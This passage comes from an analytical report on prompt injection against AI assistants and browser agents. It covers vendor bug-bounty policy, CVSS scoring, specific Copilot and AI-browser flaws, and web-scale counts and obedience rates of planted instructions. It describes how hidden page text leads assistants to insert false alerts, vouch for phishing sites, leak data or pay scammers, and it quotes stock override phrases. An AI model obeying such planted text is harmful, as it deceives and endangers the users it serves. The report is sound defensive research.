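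Workload is another, weaker reason. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google stopped accepting some reports in its open-source bounty programme after invalid submissions written with AI overwhelmed its reviewers. Vendors have good reason to protect their security staff from a similar volume of reports about misleading chatbot answers, but a second channel moves that work to another team without reducing it. Reports about AI products are also not necessarily less useful than others. In the first year of Google's AI rewards, product teams made changes in response to about one in six of more than 140 reports, much the same rate as in its other programmes.

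### Reports that fall between two teams

The main danger is that each team thinks the report belongs to the other. Security staff may see a false sentence and call it a content problem, while safety staff may see a planted attack and call it a security problem. Reports of user-dependent attacks are especially likely to get lost this way because these attacks are both content and security problems.

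Something similar may have happened at xAI. In December 2024, Willison drew attention in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* to a researcher who had spent several weeks answering the company's questions about prompt injection before it closed every report as "Informational". Some of the attacks could leak information as well as manipulate Grok's answers. The episode predates xAI's current contact file, but that file doesn't describe what the safety team will do with reports.

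Reports sent through a separate channel can also get lower priority. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that kept AI problems out of their formal programmes but offered another route, such as an online form or an email address. None of the eight paid rewards for reports sent this way. Researchers who expect neither money nor a prompt answer have more reason to publish their findings instead of reporting them privately.

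The second team may not be able to fix the problem either. Google sends content issues to people who plan training for the whole model, but training a model to be more sceptical would not have given it the right text in the font test. A report about a bad answer may therefore need an engineer who works on how the product reads pages.

Vendors can reduce these problems by accepting all reports in one place and sorting them themselves. Microsoft does this through a single portal, and OpenAI has promised to move reports between its two programmes. Researchers then don't have to know whether a false alert is a security or safety issue before they submit a report.

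It is still unclear whether OpenAI's arrangement works for attacks of this kind. Permiso reported the false alerts in ChatGPT's page summaries five weeks after the safety bounty opened, but OpenAI's replies don't show whether anyone considered the report under the safety rules. OpenAI could have made that clear by telling Permiso which team had the report and which rule it had applied.

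## Does the need for a user's action settle the matter?

Most vendors give some weight in their rules to whether the victim has to act. Makers of ordinary software faced this question long before AI assistants existed, and they have never treated the need for a user's action as enough reason to reject a report. They ask whether the product failed to protect something it was supposed to protect.

### Phishing, cross-site scripting and clickjacking

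Suppose a criminal copies a bank's login page, puts it at a similar address and emails customers a link. A customer who types in a password gives it to the criminal, but neither the browser nor the bank's website has a flaw. The browser correctly shows the page and its real address.

Reflected cross-site scripting also starts with a link, but the link leads to the bank's real website. A programming mistake on the site lets code in the link run inside the page as if the bank had written it, and that code might then read the customer's account. Everyone agrees that the site has a vulnerability, even though the victim has to follow the link. A typical entry for such a flaw in Vulners, a database of software flaws, rates its severity 6.1 out of 10 and lists user interaction as required.

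In clickjacking, an attacker loads a real website invisibly on top of a decoy page. The victim means to press "play" on the decoy but presses a button on the real site, perhaps one that changes an account setting. Security specialists treat this as a weakness in the real site, because its developers could have told browsers not to display it inside other pages.

In both of these attacks, someone tricks the user and a product then does something for the attacker that it should have refused to do, whereas phishing involves only the trick. Clickjacking is the closer of the two to the attacks on AI assistants, because the user acts on a misleading display. But it differs from the font test, where the assistant changed nothing and the user typed the command into a different program.

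Some existing practice supports the vendors' position. Many bug bounty programmes reject reports of plain text injection, in which a link makes a genuine website display the attacker's words but doesn't run any code. This is similar to a false alert in an AI assistant's summary, because in both cases the reader sees an attacker's message under a trusted name.

A Windows flaw from 2024, CVE-2024-21412, is a better precedent for the researchers. Windows warns people before they open certain files from the internet, and this flaw let an attacker send a file that opened without the warning. Microsoft acknowledged in its advisory that the attacker would still have to persuade the victim to click, but it treated the missing warning as a vulnerability and scored it 8.1.

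That case is quite like the font test, because a safety check failed and the user then took the action that completed the attack. But Microsoft built the warning as a security feature, while the maker of a general chatbot may never have meant the chatbot's assessment of a page to be one.

### What a click does to a severity score

The standard way to rate a vulnerability is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* sets out the version that Microsoft uses in its advisories.

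One of the eight inputs is user interaction, which has only two values in this version. An analyst chooses "Required" if a user must "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited" and "None" otherwise, according to *User Interaction*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure.

The score adds a number for the damage to a number for the ease of the attack. If the damage stays within the part of the system that has the flaw (CVSS calls this "scope unchanged"), the formulas are:

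Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The second formula covers how the attacker reaches the target (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether a user must act (UI). For a low-complexity attack over a network that needs no privileges, AV is 0.85, AC is 0.77 and PR is 0.85. UI is 0.85 if no user has to act and 0.62 if one does.

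The analyst adds the two results and rounds up to the next tenth, with a maximum of 10. If the impact is 0, the whole score is 0, however easy the attack is.

| Attack | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss of confidentiality, no user action | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Full loss of confidentiality, with user action | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Altered answer, with user action, if the answer's integrity is an asset | 1.41 | 2.84 | 4.3 |
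| Altered answer, with user action, if it is not | 0 | 2.84 | 0 |

The need for a user to act lowers the data theft's score by one point. It lowers the altered answer's score by the same amount, from 5.3 to 4.3. But if an analyst decides that the answer's integrity isn't an asset (something the product should protect), the altered answer's score drops to 0. The dispute therefore depends much more on that decision than on whether a user has to act.

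The score of 4.3 also depends on rating a false answer as a low loss of integrity. If the analyst rated the loss as high, the score would be 6.5, the same as for the theft of a whole mailbox, because the formula weights integrity and confidentiality equally.

The user-interaction value in CVSS covers only what a user does before the exploitation. When someone asks an assistant for a summary, gets a false alert and then calls the fraudster, the value reflects the request for the summary but not the call, which comes after the assistant has produced the alert.

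The later call affects the impact instead. FIRST tells analysts to count only a reasonable final outcome that they are confident the attacker can achieve. An analyst could be confident that a reliable attack will produce the alert, but could hardly be confident that a particular user will call the number and hand over a password. A vendor can therefore reasonably leave the stolen password out of the score, but it still has to decide what to do about the false answer.

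CVSS measures the severity of flaws that somebody has already accepted as vulnerabilities, so it can't be used to decide whether a flaw counts as one. A vendor that rejects a report would say there is nothing to score.

### Is the assistant's answer something to protect?

The CVSS specification defines integrity as "the trustworthiness and veracity of information". A fake account alert is neither trustworthy nor true, so a plain reading of the definition supports the researchers' position.

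The vendors can reply that a loss of integrity normally means someone changed data without permission. A summary doesn't exist until the assistant writes it, and the attacker changed only their own web page. Similarly, spammers constantly influence search engine results, and nobody requests a CVE identifier for each misleading result.

This reply is weaker when the reader can't tell who is making the claim. A search result shows the address of the site it came from, but ChatGPT's false account alert didn't show which site it came from.

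A vendor could avoid the comparison with search spam by defining the protected asset more narrowly, as the user's ability to tell the vendor's statements from those of a web page. It would not have to guarantee that every answer is true. An accurate summary of a dishonest page would then score 0, and the false account alert would score 4.3. The font test would count only if the vendor also treated the safety verdict as a security feature, as Microsoft does with the Windows warning.

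Microsoft's scores for two Copilot flaws suggest that it sometimes counts integrity. The first is the flaw in email summaries that received a CVE identifier in March 2026. Positive Technologies credits Andi Ahmeti of Permiso with finding it. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes Permiso's tests of three ways to summarise an email. Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes refused to process a suspicious message. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary followed by text the attacker wanted.

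GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), a public record of the flaw, gives Microsoft's score as 7.1, with a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity. The confidentiality loss alone would have scored 6.5, so the integrity loss added 0.6. The integrity loss alone would have scored 4.3, as in the third row of the table. The record doesn't specify the integrity loss, but a manipulated summary is an obvious candidate.

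The second flaw, which Microsoft listed in June 2026 as a "tampering" vulnerability in Copilot, involved no loss of confidentiality. It required a user's action, but Microsoft still rated it critical, with a CVSS score of 6.5 for integrity alone. The advisory doesn't identify what an attacker could alter. An attacker could probably alter more than the wording of an answer, since Microsoft's severity table gives no rating to attacks that only influence what the model writes.

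### One-click flaws that Microsoft fixed

The data-security company Varonis found three attacks on Copilot that needed a click, and Microsoft fixed them all.

The first, Reprompt, used a single link to take over a session of Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and extract data from it. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

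SearchLeak followed in June 2026 and affected the business version of Copilot. When the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot searched their emails, calendar and files and leaked what it found. The victim didn't type anything or click again, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains. The most urgent risk was the theft of login codes and password-reset links that were still valid. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rated the flaw critical, gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 and said it was already fixed.

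The published scores for SearchLeak match the first two rows of the table. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The database's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026) shows that on 18 June the two organisations agreed on seven of the eight inputs to the score and differed only on user interaction, which the government's analysts had "not identified".

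This may have been due to a lack of information, because Microsoft's short public description doesn't mention a link. By 26 June the flaw was no longer on the National Vulnerability Database's list of differences, and The Next Web had reported that both organisations scored it 6.5. The disagreement was about one point of severity, and neither organisation suggested that needing a click meant SearchLeak wasn't a vulnerability.

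Varonis's third attack, CoSnitch, also affected the consumer version and needed one click. Notebookcheck reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026. Microsoft scored it 8.8 and rated the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. That score is above the 7.5 for a data theft that needs no click, so a flaw that depends on a user's action can be more serious than one that doesn't.

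The Next Web also compares SearchLeak with EchoLeak, an earlier Copilot flaw that needed no user action and scored 9.3. It attributes SearchLeak's lower score to the click, but the click accounts for only about one point of the 2.8-point gap. The rest must come from other differences between the two attacks.

These repairs are good evidence against closing a report merely because the victim had to do something. They are much weaker evidence that Microsoft would fix every misleading answer, because in each case Copilot gave away the data by itself after the victim clicked, so the victim never had an answer to judge. Varonis's attacks resemble cross-site scripting, while the false alert is closer to text injection.

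### When the assistant can act

With browser agents, a page that deceives the model can cause harm that would otherwise require deceiving a person. LayerX demonstrated this in its BioShocking report, which OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) dates to 30 June. The name recalls the video-game theme of LayerX's font test, but the attack is different.

LayerX tested ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. A malicious page got all six to expose sensitive information, which could include saved passwords and the cookies that keep a person logged in. Android Authority reports that the agents copied the data and sent it to the attacker themselves, so the user didn't have to believe an answer or follow any advice.

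The vendors' answers, which again come from LayerX, were mixed. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* gives these dates and outcomes:

- **OpenAI** received the report on 30 October 2025 and fixed the problem in Atlas.
- **Anthropic** received it on 26 January 2026 and tried to fix it, but LayerX found that the patch failed.
- **Perplexity** received it on 20 October 2025 and closed or ignored it.
- **The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma** did not respond to reports sent on 30 October 2025.

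OpenAI and Anthropic both rejected the font report in December 2025, but both tried to fix this flaw. That is at least consistent with their bounty rules, which distinguish leaked data from bad advice.

Perplexity's decision is harder to understand. It had defended its rejection of the font report partly on the grounds that nobody had gained unauthorised access to user data. BioShocking did expose user data, and Perplexity closed that report anyway. Its reasons are not public, so it may have disputed the findings or mishandled the report, as it did with HashJack. The user's responsibility can't explain the decision, because the agent sent the data.

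The same error can therefore fall on either side of the vendors' line, depending on what the product can do. If a page causes a page-reading assistant to misidentify a fraudulent site as genuine, the assistant tells the user that the site is genuine. A browser agent that makes the same error might enter the user's password there. A vendor that adds an agent to an existing assistant may need to re-examine reports it closed when the product could only answer in text.

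### Whether a confirmation prompt counts as the user's action

LayerX recommends that agents ask for explicit confirmation before sensitive actions, as ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* also reports. This seems sensible, but it creates a problem for any rule that excludes attacks that need a user to act. Once the agent asks before sending a password, the theft succeeds only if the user approves. The vendor could then call the same attack social engineering and close the report, even if the confirmation prompt misled the user.

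CVSS counts the approval as a user's action. Version 4.0 splits the old "Required" value into "Passive" and "Active". CERT/CC describes passive interactions as involuntary ones in which the user does not "actively subvert protections". An ordinary visit to a harmful page would usually be passive, and asking for a summary of the page presumably would be too. The standard lists accepting a prompt or a security warning as an example of active interaction. An active step lowers the severity more than a passive one, but the flaw is still a vulnerability.

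The score doesn't depend on how informative the prompt was, although that matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible. Suppose an agent is about to send a saved password to an unknown website. If the prompt says so and identifies the website, a user who approves does so despite an accurate warning, and the vendor has a good case for calling the result social engineering. If the misled model writes the prompt and describes the action only as submitting the final answer to a puzzle, the user doesn't know what they are approving. This resembles clickjacking, where the victim clicks a real button without seeing what it does.

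How often prompts appear also matters, because a user who gets an accurate prompt every few seconds will probably start approving them without reading. The vendor chose that frequency.

Microsoft's handling of HashJack suggests that the company doesn't consider a confirmation prompt enough protection on its own. Edge already asked for confirmation before it opened a planted link, and Microsoft fixed the problem anyway.

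### The definition in EU law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. It takes its definition of "cyber threat" from an earlier EU law, which includes anything that could harm computer systems, "the users of such systems and other persons".

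Neither definition excludes attacks that need the victim's help, and the second expressly covers harm to users. A regulator could therefore treat a misleading answer as a vulnerability on a fairly ordinary reading of the words. But "weakness" and "flaw" don't specify what the product was supposed to do, so a vendor could argue that an assistant which summarises a false page has worked as designed.

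The Act also doesn't cover every assistant. It applies to products with digital elements, which include software that people install. They also include any remote processing the software needs to work, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. An AI browser, a browser extension or a phone app would normally qualify, and the vendor's model would probably count as part of the product even though it runs on a remote server. The Act lists browsers among its "important" products, which face stricter checks.

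A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally outside the Act. The Act might therefore cover a false alert in a vendor's phone app but not the same alert on the vendor's website. Other EU rules, chiefly the NIS2 directive on network security, cover many cloud services.

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

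A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger these duties. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission, and the font test, HashJack and BioShocking were all experiments. Even if an attack had a real victim, the manufacturer would first have to accept that the misleading answer was a vulnerability, which is the point in dispute.

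The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to protect the integrity of the data their products process against manipulation the user hasn't authorised. Researchers could argue that a summary is such data and that hidden text manipulates it. Manufacturers also won't be allowed to sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which are those an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". For an attack that needs the user to act, those conditions would presumably include how often people do what the false answer tells them.

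## Are users being harmed, and how often would such an attack work?

A user-dependent attack harms someone only if they ask an assistant about a page that contains hidden instructions, the assistant gives the misleading answer, and they then act on it. Researchers have studied each of these steps, though the evidence gets weaker from one step to the next, and there appears to be no published study that measures the whole sequence.

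### Planted instructions on the live web

The largest count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to an AI system.

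Researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, brought the total to about 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages. The Censys and Shodan searches targeted suspicious phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common the practice is.

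People seem to copy these instructions from one another, since 54 templates account for 95% of cases. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. The instructions also tend to stay online. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained hidden instructions in that copy.

Many of these instructions would never reach an ordinary user's assistant. Browsers never display about 70% of them. Some of these are in HTTP headers, the technical fields a server sends with each page, which a page-reading tool may not pass to the model. The rates were also lower among the 10,000 most popular sites.

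In the Common Crawl data, 81% of the instructions came from the operators of the sites they appeared on. Only 220 were in comments and other posts by visitors, where an attacker would have to put text to reach readers of someone else's site.

The count is a minimum because the search could miss instructions in other languages or in unusual wording, and a site can show planted text only to AI systems. These gaps matter particularly for attacks that need a user to act, since a false account alert can consist of ordinary sentences. LayerX's font page contained no instructions, so no search for instructions could have found it.

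### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose, and some fell into more than one category.

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | Do not reuse this profile |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
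| Promoting a site, product or person | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | Reveal the developer's instructions |

Most of the people who hid instructions in web pages were apparently trying to annoy, block or detect automated visitors. The promotional instructions could mislead a user, but usually only about how good a product is.

The template closest to a user-dependent attack is an instruction for the assistant to send the user to a different website. All 1,262 occurrences were on one site, whose 359 affected pages make up about 3% of the total. The wording alone doesn't show whether the destination was fraudulent.

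Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026, with broadly similar results. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away, and requests to add helpful context to a summary. A few instructions were written to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

Google also found 32% more malicious instructions in the February 2026 archive than in the one from November 2025. It gave no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive leaves out most social media, where others have seen planted instructions.

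Pranks still dominated in a more recent but narrower scan. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million page responses from September for the security company Signals Corps. Nearly all of the 7,959 sites that sent a header aimed at AI systems used it only to point to another file or service. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. A week later, the company reported finding injection attempts in two of the files that 113,457 sites offer to AI systems as a guide.

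### Attempts by fraudsters and marketers

A few cases do involve fraud. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden text promoting a phishing site that impersonated a betting platform. It also describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" containing hidden text intended to make an AI reviewer approve it. If that worked, the ad could defraud shoppers who hadn't consulted an AI assistant. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in real use.

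In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two more campaigns. In the first, a page disguised as software documentation told AI agents to buy a $3 licence key. An agent with access to a payment method could do this without the user's help, so the attack isn't user-dependent. The page also offered the fake key to human visitors.

The second campaign is much closer to the attacks in dispute. Fraudsters copied the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid text telling AI systems that the copy was the official site. The text listed searches for which the copy should rank first, including "Is DeBank safe?" A user who asked an assistant that question could get a link to the fake site along with a reassurance, but would still have to trust the link for the attack to work.

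Zscaler did not document a victim of either campaign. The cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam had received money, but according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, none of the payments matched the small sum the page requested. They were larger, so they may have come from earlier frauds.

Marketers have been more active than fraudsters. In February 2026 Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different such requests from 31 companies in web addresses sent by email. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

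These instructions were in a link rather than hidden in a page, and the user could in principle read them before clicking. Any harm would come later, if the assistant recommended the company and the user took the advice. Microsoft gave hypothetical examples of this, such as an executive who signs a large contract because of a biased recommendation. It did not count how many assistants stored the instruction, and noted that some of the behaviours no longer worked in its own Copilot. Still, dozens of companies thought it worthwhile to try to influence other people's AI assistants.

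### How often models obey

To test whether planted instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 different instructions from their collection, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and checked every answer by hand.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
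|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page, with its structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following 8% of the plain-text instructions. Larger models and the closed commercial ones followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of them, and a far smaller share of those in other formats.

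The researchers warn that the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models, which made those runs fail. These failures don't seem to explain most of the difference from plain text. Without the failed runs, the rate for HTML rises only to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. The snapshots had few failures and a rate of 1.1%, so keeping the page's structure probably does help.

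The closed models pointed out the planted instruction in about a quarter of trials. In six trials across all the models, a model identified the instruction but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

It is hard to tell from these rates how often a deliberate fraud would succeed. Most of the instructions on the live web are crude, and a request for random numbers obviously conflicts with a request for a summary. A false account alert only has to add a few plausible sentences to an otherwise normal answer. OpenAI's example of a planted email with a plausible office pretext worked half the time in testing, which suggests a careful attacker could succeed much more often than 4% of the time. However, the trials used models without the extra protections that a commercial product may have.

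The plain-text rate may also be too low because plain text doesn't include headers. If some of the sampled instructions came from headers, the models never received them in that format.

### Why an earlier test found higher rates

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) found much higher rates. They built 282 web pages, half with a planted instruction, and asked two models for a one-paragraph summary of each. The instructions influenced Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 41 of 140 pages (29%) and Google's Gemma 9B on 22 (16%).

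The main reason for the difference is probably who wrote the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues used whatever people had put online, including text written to block or confuse bots. Verma and Yadav wrote their own for the experiment, and at least some were easy to follow while summarizing a page. In one example, the instruction was to write the summary in the style of a pirate, and the model did so while still describing the page correctly. A model can also follow an instruction to add a false alert without abandoning its task.

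The pages were different too. Verma and Yadav's were artificial, and in the pirate example the visible text was meaningless business jargon, so the model had little real content to respond to besides the planted instruction. Verma and Yadav also tested only two models, and Khodayari and colleagues found that models vary widely.

Both models received the full HTML as well as the visible text. According to the later study, the HTML should have given them clues that the instructions were hidden, yet the rates were still high. Access to the HTML therefore doesn't reliably protect a model against a hidden instruction that fits its task.

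The averages also combine methods with very different success rates. Verma and Yadav tried eight ways of hiding text, and only four of them ever worked. An attacker who had tested the methods would use one that works, so the average across all eight may understate the threat.

Smaller tests show that an attack's success depends a lot on the situation. Zscaler gave the fake DeBank site to 26 models. Two judged it trustworthy, one when given the site alone and the other when given it alongside other websites. No model made this mistake when it also had the real site for comparison. In the payment scam, four of the 26 models paid.

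The user's wording also affects whether an attack works. In tests by Andrews, three Claude models found instructions in headers and by default did not act on them. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they followed the header instructions in seven of nine runs. Such a request is natural from someone who wants help installing software.

### Whether people follow an assistant's bad advice

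The closest experiment on the third link, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), had only 15 participants, who were told they were trying out a new cybersecurity chatbot. Each person used it to complete five tasks on a Windows computer, such as choosing a password and setting up antivirus software. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice.

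Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none. The chatbot could give remarkably poor advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning off the automatic screen lock.

People were most suspicious when the advice conflicted with what they already knew, as with encryption and screen locks. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's reason, that one program might catch what another missed, matched their own beliefs. A fraudster would presumably choose a subject the user knows little about.

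With 15 participants, the result is very imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would follow all the advice runs from about 30% to 75%. The setting also encouraged trust, because participants had just received three rounds of good advice, they could not look anything up online, and a mistake would not have damaged their own computers.

Lit and colleagues also produced the bad advice differently, by altering the model itself, whereas a web page usually affects only one answer. That difference probably matters little to a user who sees only the answer. But calling a stranger and reading out a login code gives the user more chances to become suspicious than following poor advice about a password does.

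For comparison, *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) tested ordinary deceptions that didn't involve an AI assistant. Twelve people looked at or listened to examples of phishing emails, text messages, phone calls and pop-ups. When the message appealed to authority, they were inclined to go along with it 13.3% of the time. The rate was 33% for emails tailored to the recipient and 50% for phishing emails that appealed to curiosity.

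People who refused often said the message had come through the wrong channel or looked illegitimate. A false alert in an assistant's answer lacks some of those clues, so more people might well comply. But the two experiments are too small and too different to estimate an assistant's effect by subtracting one result from the other. It is unclear whether people would believe a summary that conflicted with the page in front of them.

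### People who run commands themselves

The font test required the victim to type a command into a terminal, and ClickFix scams show that people do enter commands when a web page tells them to. A typical ClickFix page shows a fake check that the visitor is human, then directs the visitor to paste a command into a trusted system window. The command installs malware, and security software may let it through because the user entered it.

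ClickFix was the leading way of delivering malware between March and May 2026, according to a ReliaQuest analysis reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*. SecurityBrief UK reports that ClickFix accounted for 14.9% of initial access activity, or the ways attackers first got into a system. ReliaQuest, a security company, had also attributed the largest share of malware incidents to ClickFix in the previous quarter.

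Cyber Daily's *ClickFix spear-phishing technique tops Q2 malware charts* (2026) quotes ReliaQuest as saying that it measures ClickFix through the attack techniques associated with it, so these figures are not a count of victims. They also exclude people who saw a ClickFix page and closed it. The figures show that enough people complete the last step to make the scam worthwhile, but not what proportion do.

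Phishing also relies on users to act, and it still works. Cisco Talos found it in over half of the incidents its response team handled in the second quarter of 2026, up from about a third in the first. Vendors therefore can't dismiss an attack as unrealistic just because it needs a user to act.

ClickFix may also help explain why criminals have shown so little interest in AI summaries. They already have a method that works, and it doesn't depend on the victim using an assistant or on the assistant obeying. CloudSEK combined the two in a demonstration, described by iTnews, that had no victims. It hid ClickFix instructions in web pages, and these often completely replaced the visible content in the assistant's summary.

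### An illustrative calculation

We can multiply the links to see how small rates behave at a very large scale. Suppose that a billion people each ask an assistant to summarise one web page a week. The expected number who act on a planted deception is

N × e × c × a

where N is the number of summaries, e is the share of pages that contain a deceptive instruction, c is the share of those cases in which the assistant passes on the deception, and a is the share of misled users who then act.

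The estimate of e starts from the Common Crawl search, which found planted instructions on about eight pages in a million. If 3% of those instructions were deceptive, roughly the share with the template that sends users to another site, about 240 of the billion summaries would involve a deceptive instruction. If c is 4%, the rate for plain text, the assistant would mislead about 10 people. If a is 13%, the rate for appeals to authority, about one of them would act.

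The table varies these assumptions. The higher value of c is Verma and Yadav's result for Llama, and the higher value of a is the share of people in the chatbot experiment who followed all the bad advice. One deceptive page in 10,000 is a guess at what a large criminal campaign might achieve.

| Illustrative case | Summaries of deceptive pages per week | c | a | People who act per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
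| Web as measured, lower rates | 240 | 4% | 13% | about 1 |
| Web as measured, higher rates | 240 | 29% | 53% | about 37 |
| One page in 10,000, lower rates | 100,000 | 4% | 13% | about 520 |
| One page in 10,000, higher rates | 100,000 | 29% | 53% | about 15,000 |

None of these is an estimate of actual victims. The inputs come from different studies of different things, and two depend on experiments with 15 people or fewer. People also don't choose pages at random. They mostly visit popular sites, where planted instructions are less common, but fraudsters work hard to push their pages up in search results. Someone who clicks a link may also leave before losing anything.

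The calculation is more useful for showing which factor matters most. Raising c and a from their lower to their higher values multiplies the result by about 30. Raising the share of deceptive pages multiplies it by more than 400, and that share depends largely on what criminals choose to do. The current low numbers could therefore rise quickly even if models and users stayed the same.

An attacker can also skip the first step by sending the page or email directly to people. At the lower rates, about one in 190 of those who asked for a summary would then act. Ordinary deception worked far more often in the laboratory, on 13% of attempts. An attack that got past the model only 4% of the time would work less often than lying to the person directly, even if every user believed the assistant. An attack that got past the model 29% of the time would work more often than lying if at least about half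 of the misled users acted.

But an attacker can try to deceive both the person and the AI agent with the same page, as in the payment scam Zscaler described. Adding the hidden text to that page took its author almost no effort.

### What missing reports of victims can show

There appears to be no well-documented case of a person losing money or data by acting on an answer that hidden instructions in a web page caused an assistant to give. A vendor could reasonably treat this as evidence that the risk is small. The strength of that evidence depends on whether we would expect to hear about victims if they existed.

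In many cases, we probably wouldn't know that hidden instructions had harmed a user. Someone who calls a fraudulent number from a summary would most likely report a phone scam to their bank, and might not mention the assistant or know that a web page had influenced it. Investigators of a ClickFix attack may find the command the victim ran but not what persuaded them to run it. Small losses are especially easy to miss. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attackers in the payment scam may have asked for only a few dollars to avoid fraud alerts and users' suspicion.

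The evidence on the page can disappear too. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked instructions they had found in the visible structure of pages, and about a third were gone. The user may still have the conversation, but an investigator could no longer compare it with the page that caused it.

Incident registers can also overstate harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the campaigns Zscaler found resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's own report documents no such loss, and the text of the OECD entry is AI-generated. The evidence behind the entry is a sandbox test and a wallet with unrelated payments, so it is not a confirmed case.

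The lack of reported victims is evidence against the largest figures in the table. If 15,000 people a week were acting on planted answers, banks, police or security companies would probably have noticed a pattern, and several of the security companies would have been eager to publish it. But a few dozen victims a week, scattered across the world, could easily go unreported.

Current evidence is also a poor guide to the coming years. Google, which has often closed reports of attacks that need a user to act, expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and criminals can use AI to make attacks cheaper.

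## Can the problem be fixed at a reasonable cost?

No vendor says it has removed the weakness behind these attacks, which is that a language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction. But an attacker also needs a particular route, such as invisible characters or an answer that displays links from the page. Vendors can close many of these routes individually, some with little effort.

### Lowering the odds and blocking an outcome

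*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* divides defences into two kinds. Probabilistic defences, such as training a model to distrust web pages, make attacks less likely to work but will miss some. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. One example is a program that removes every image from an answer, since no text on a web page can make it leave one in.

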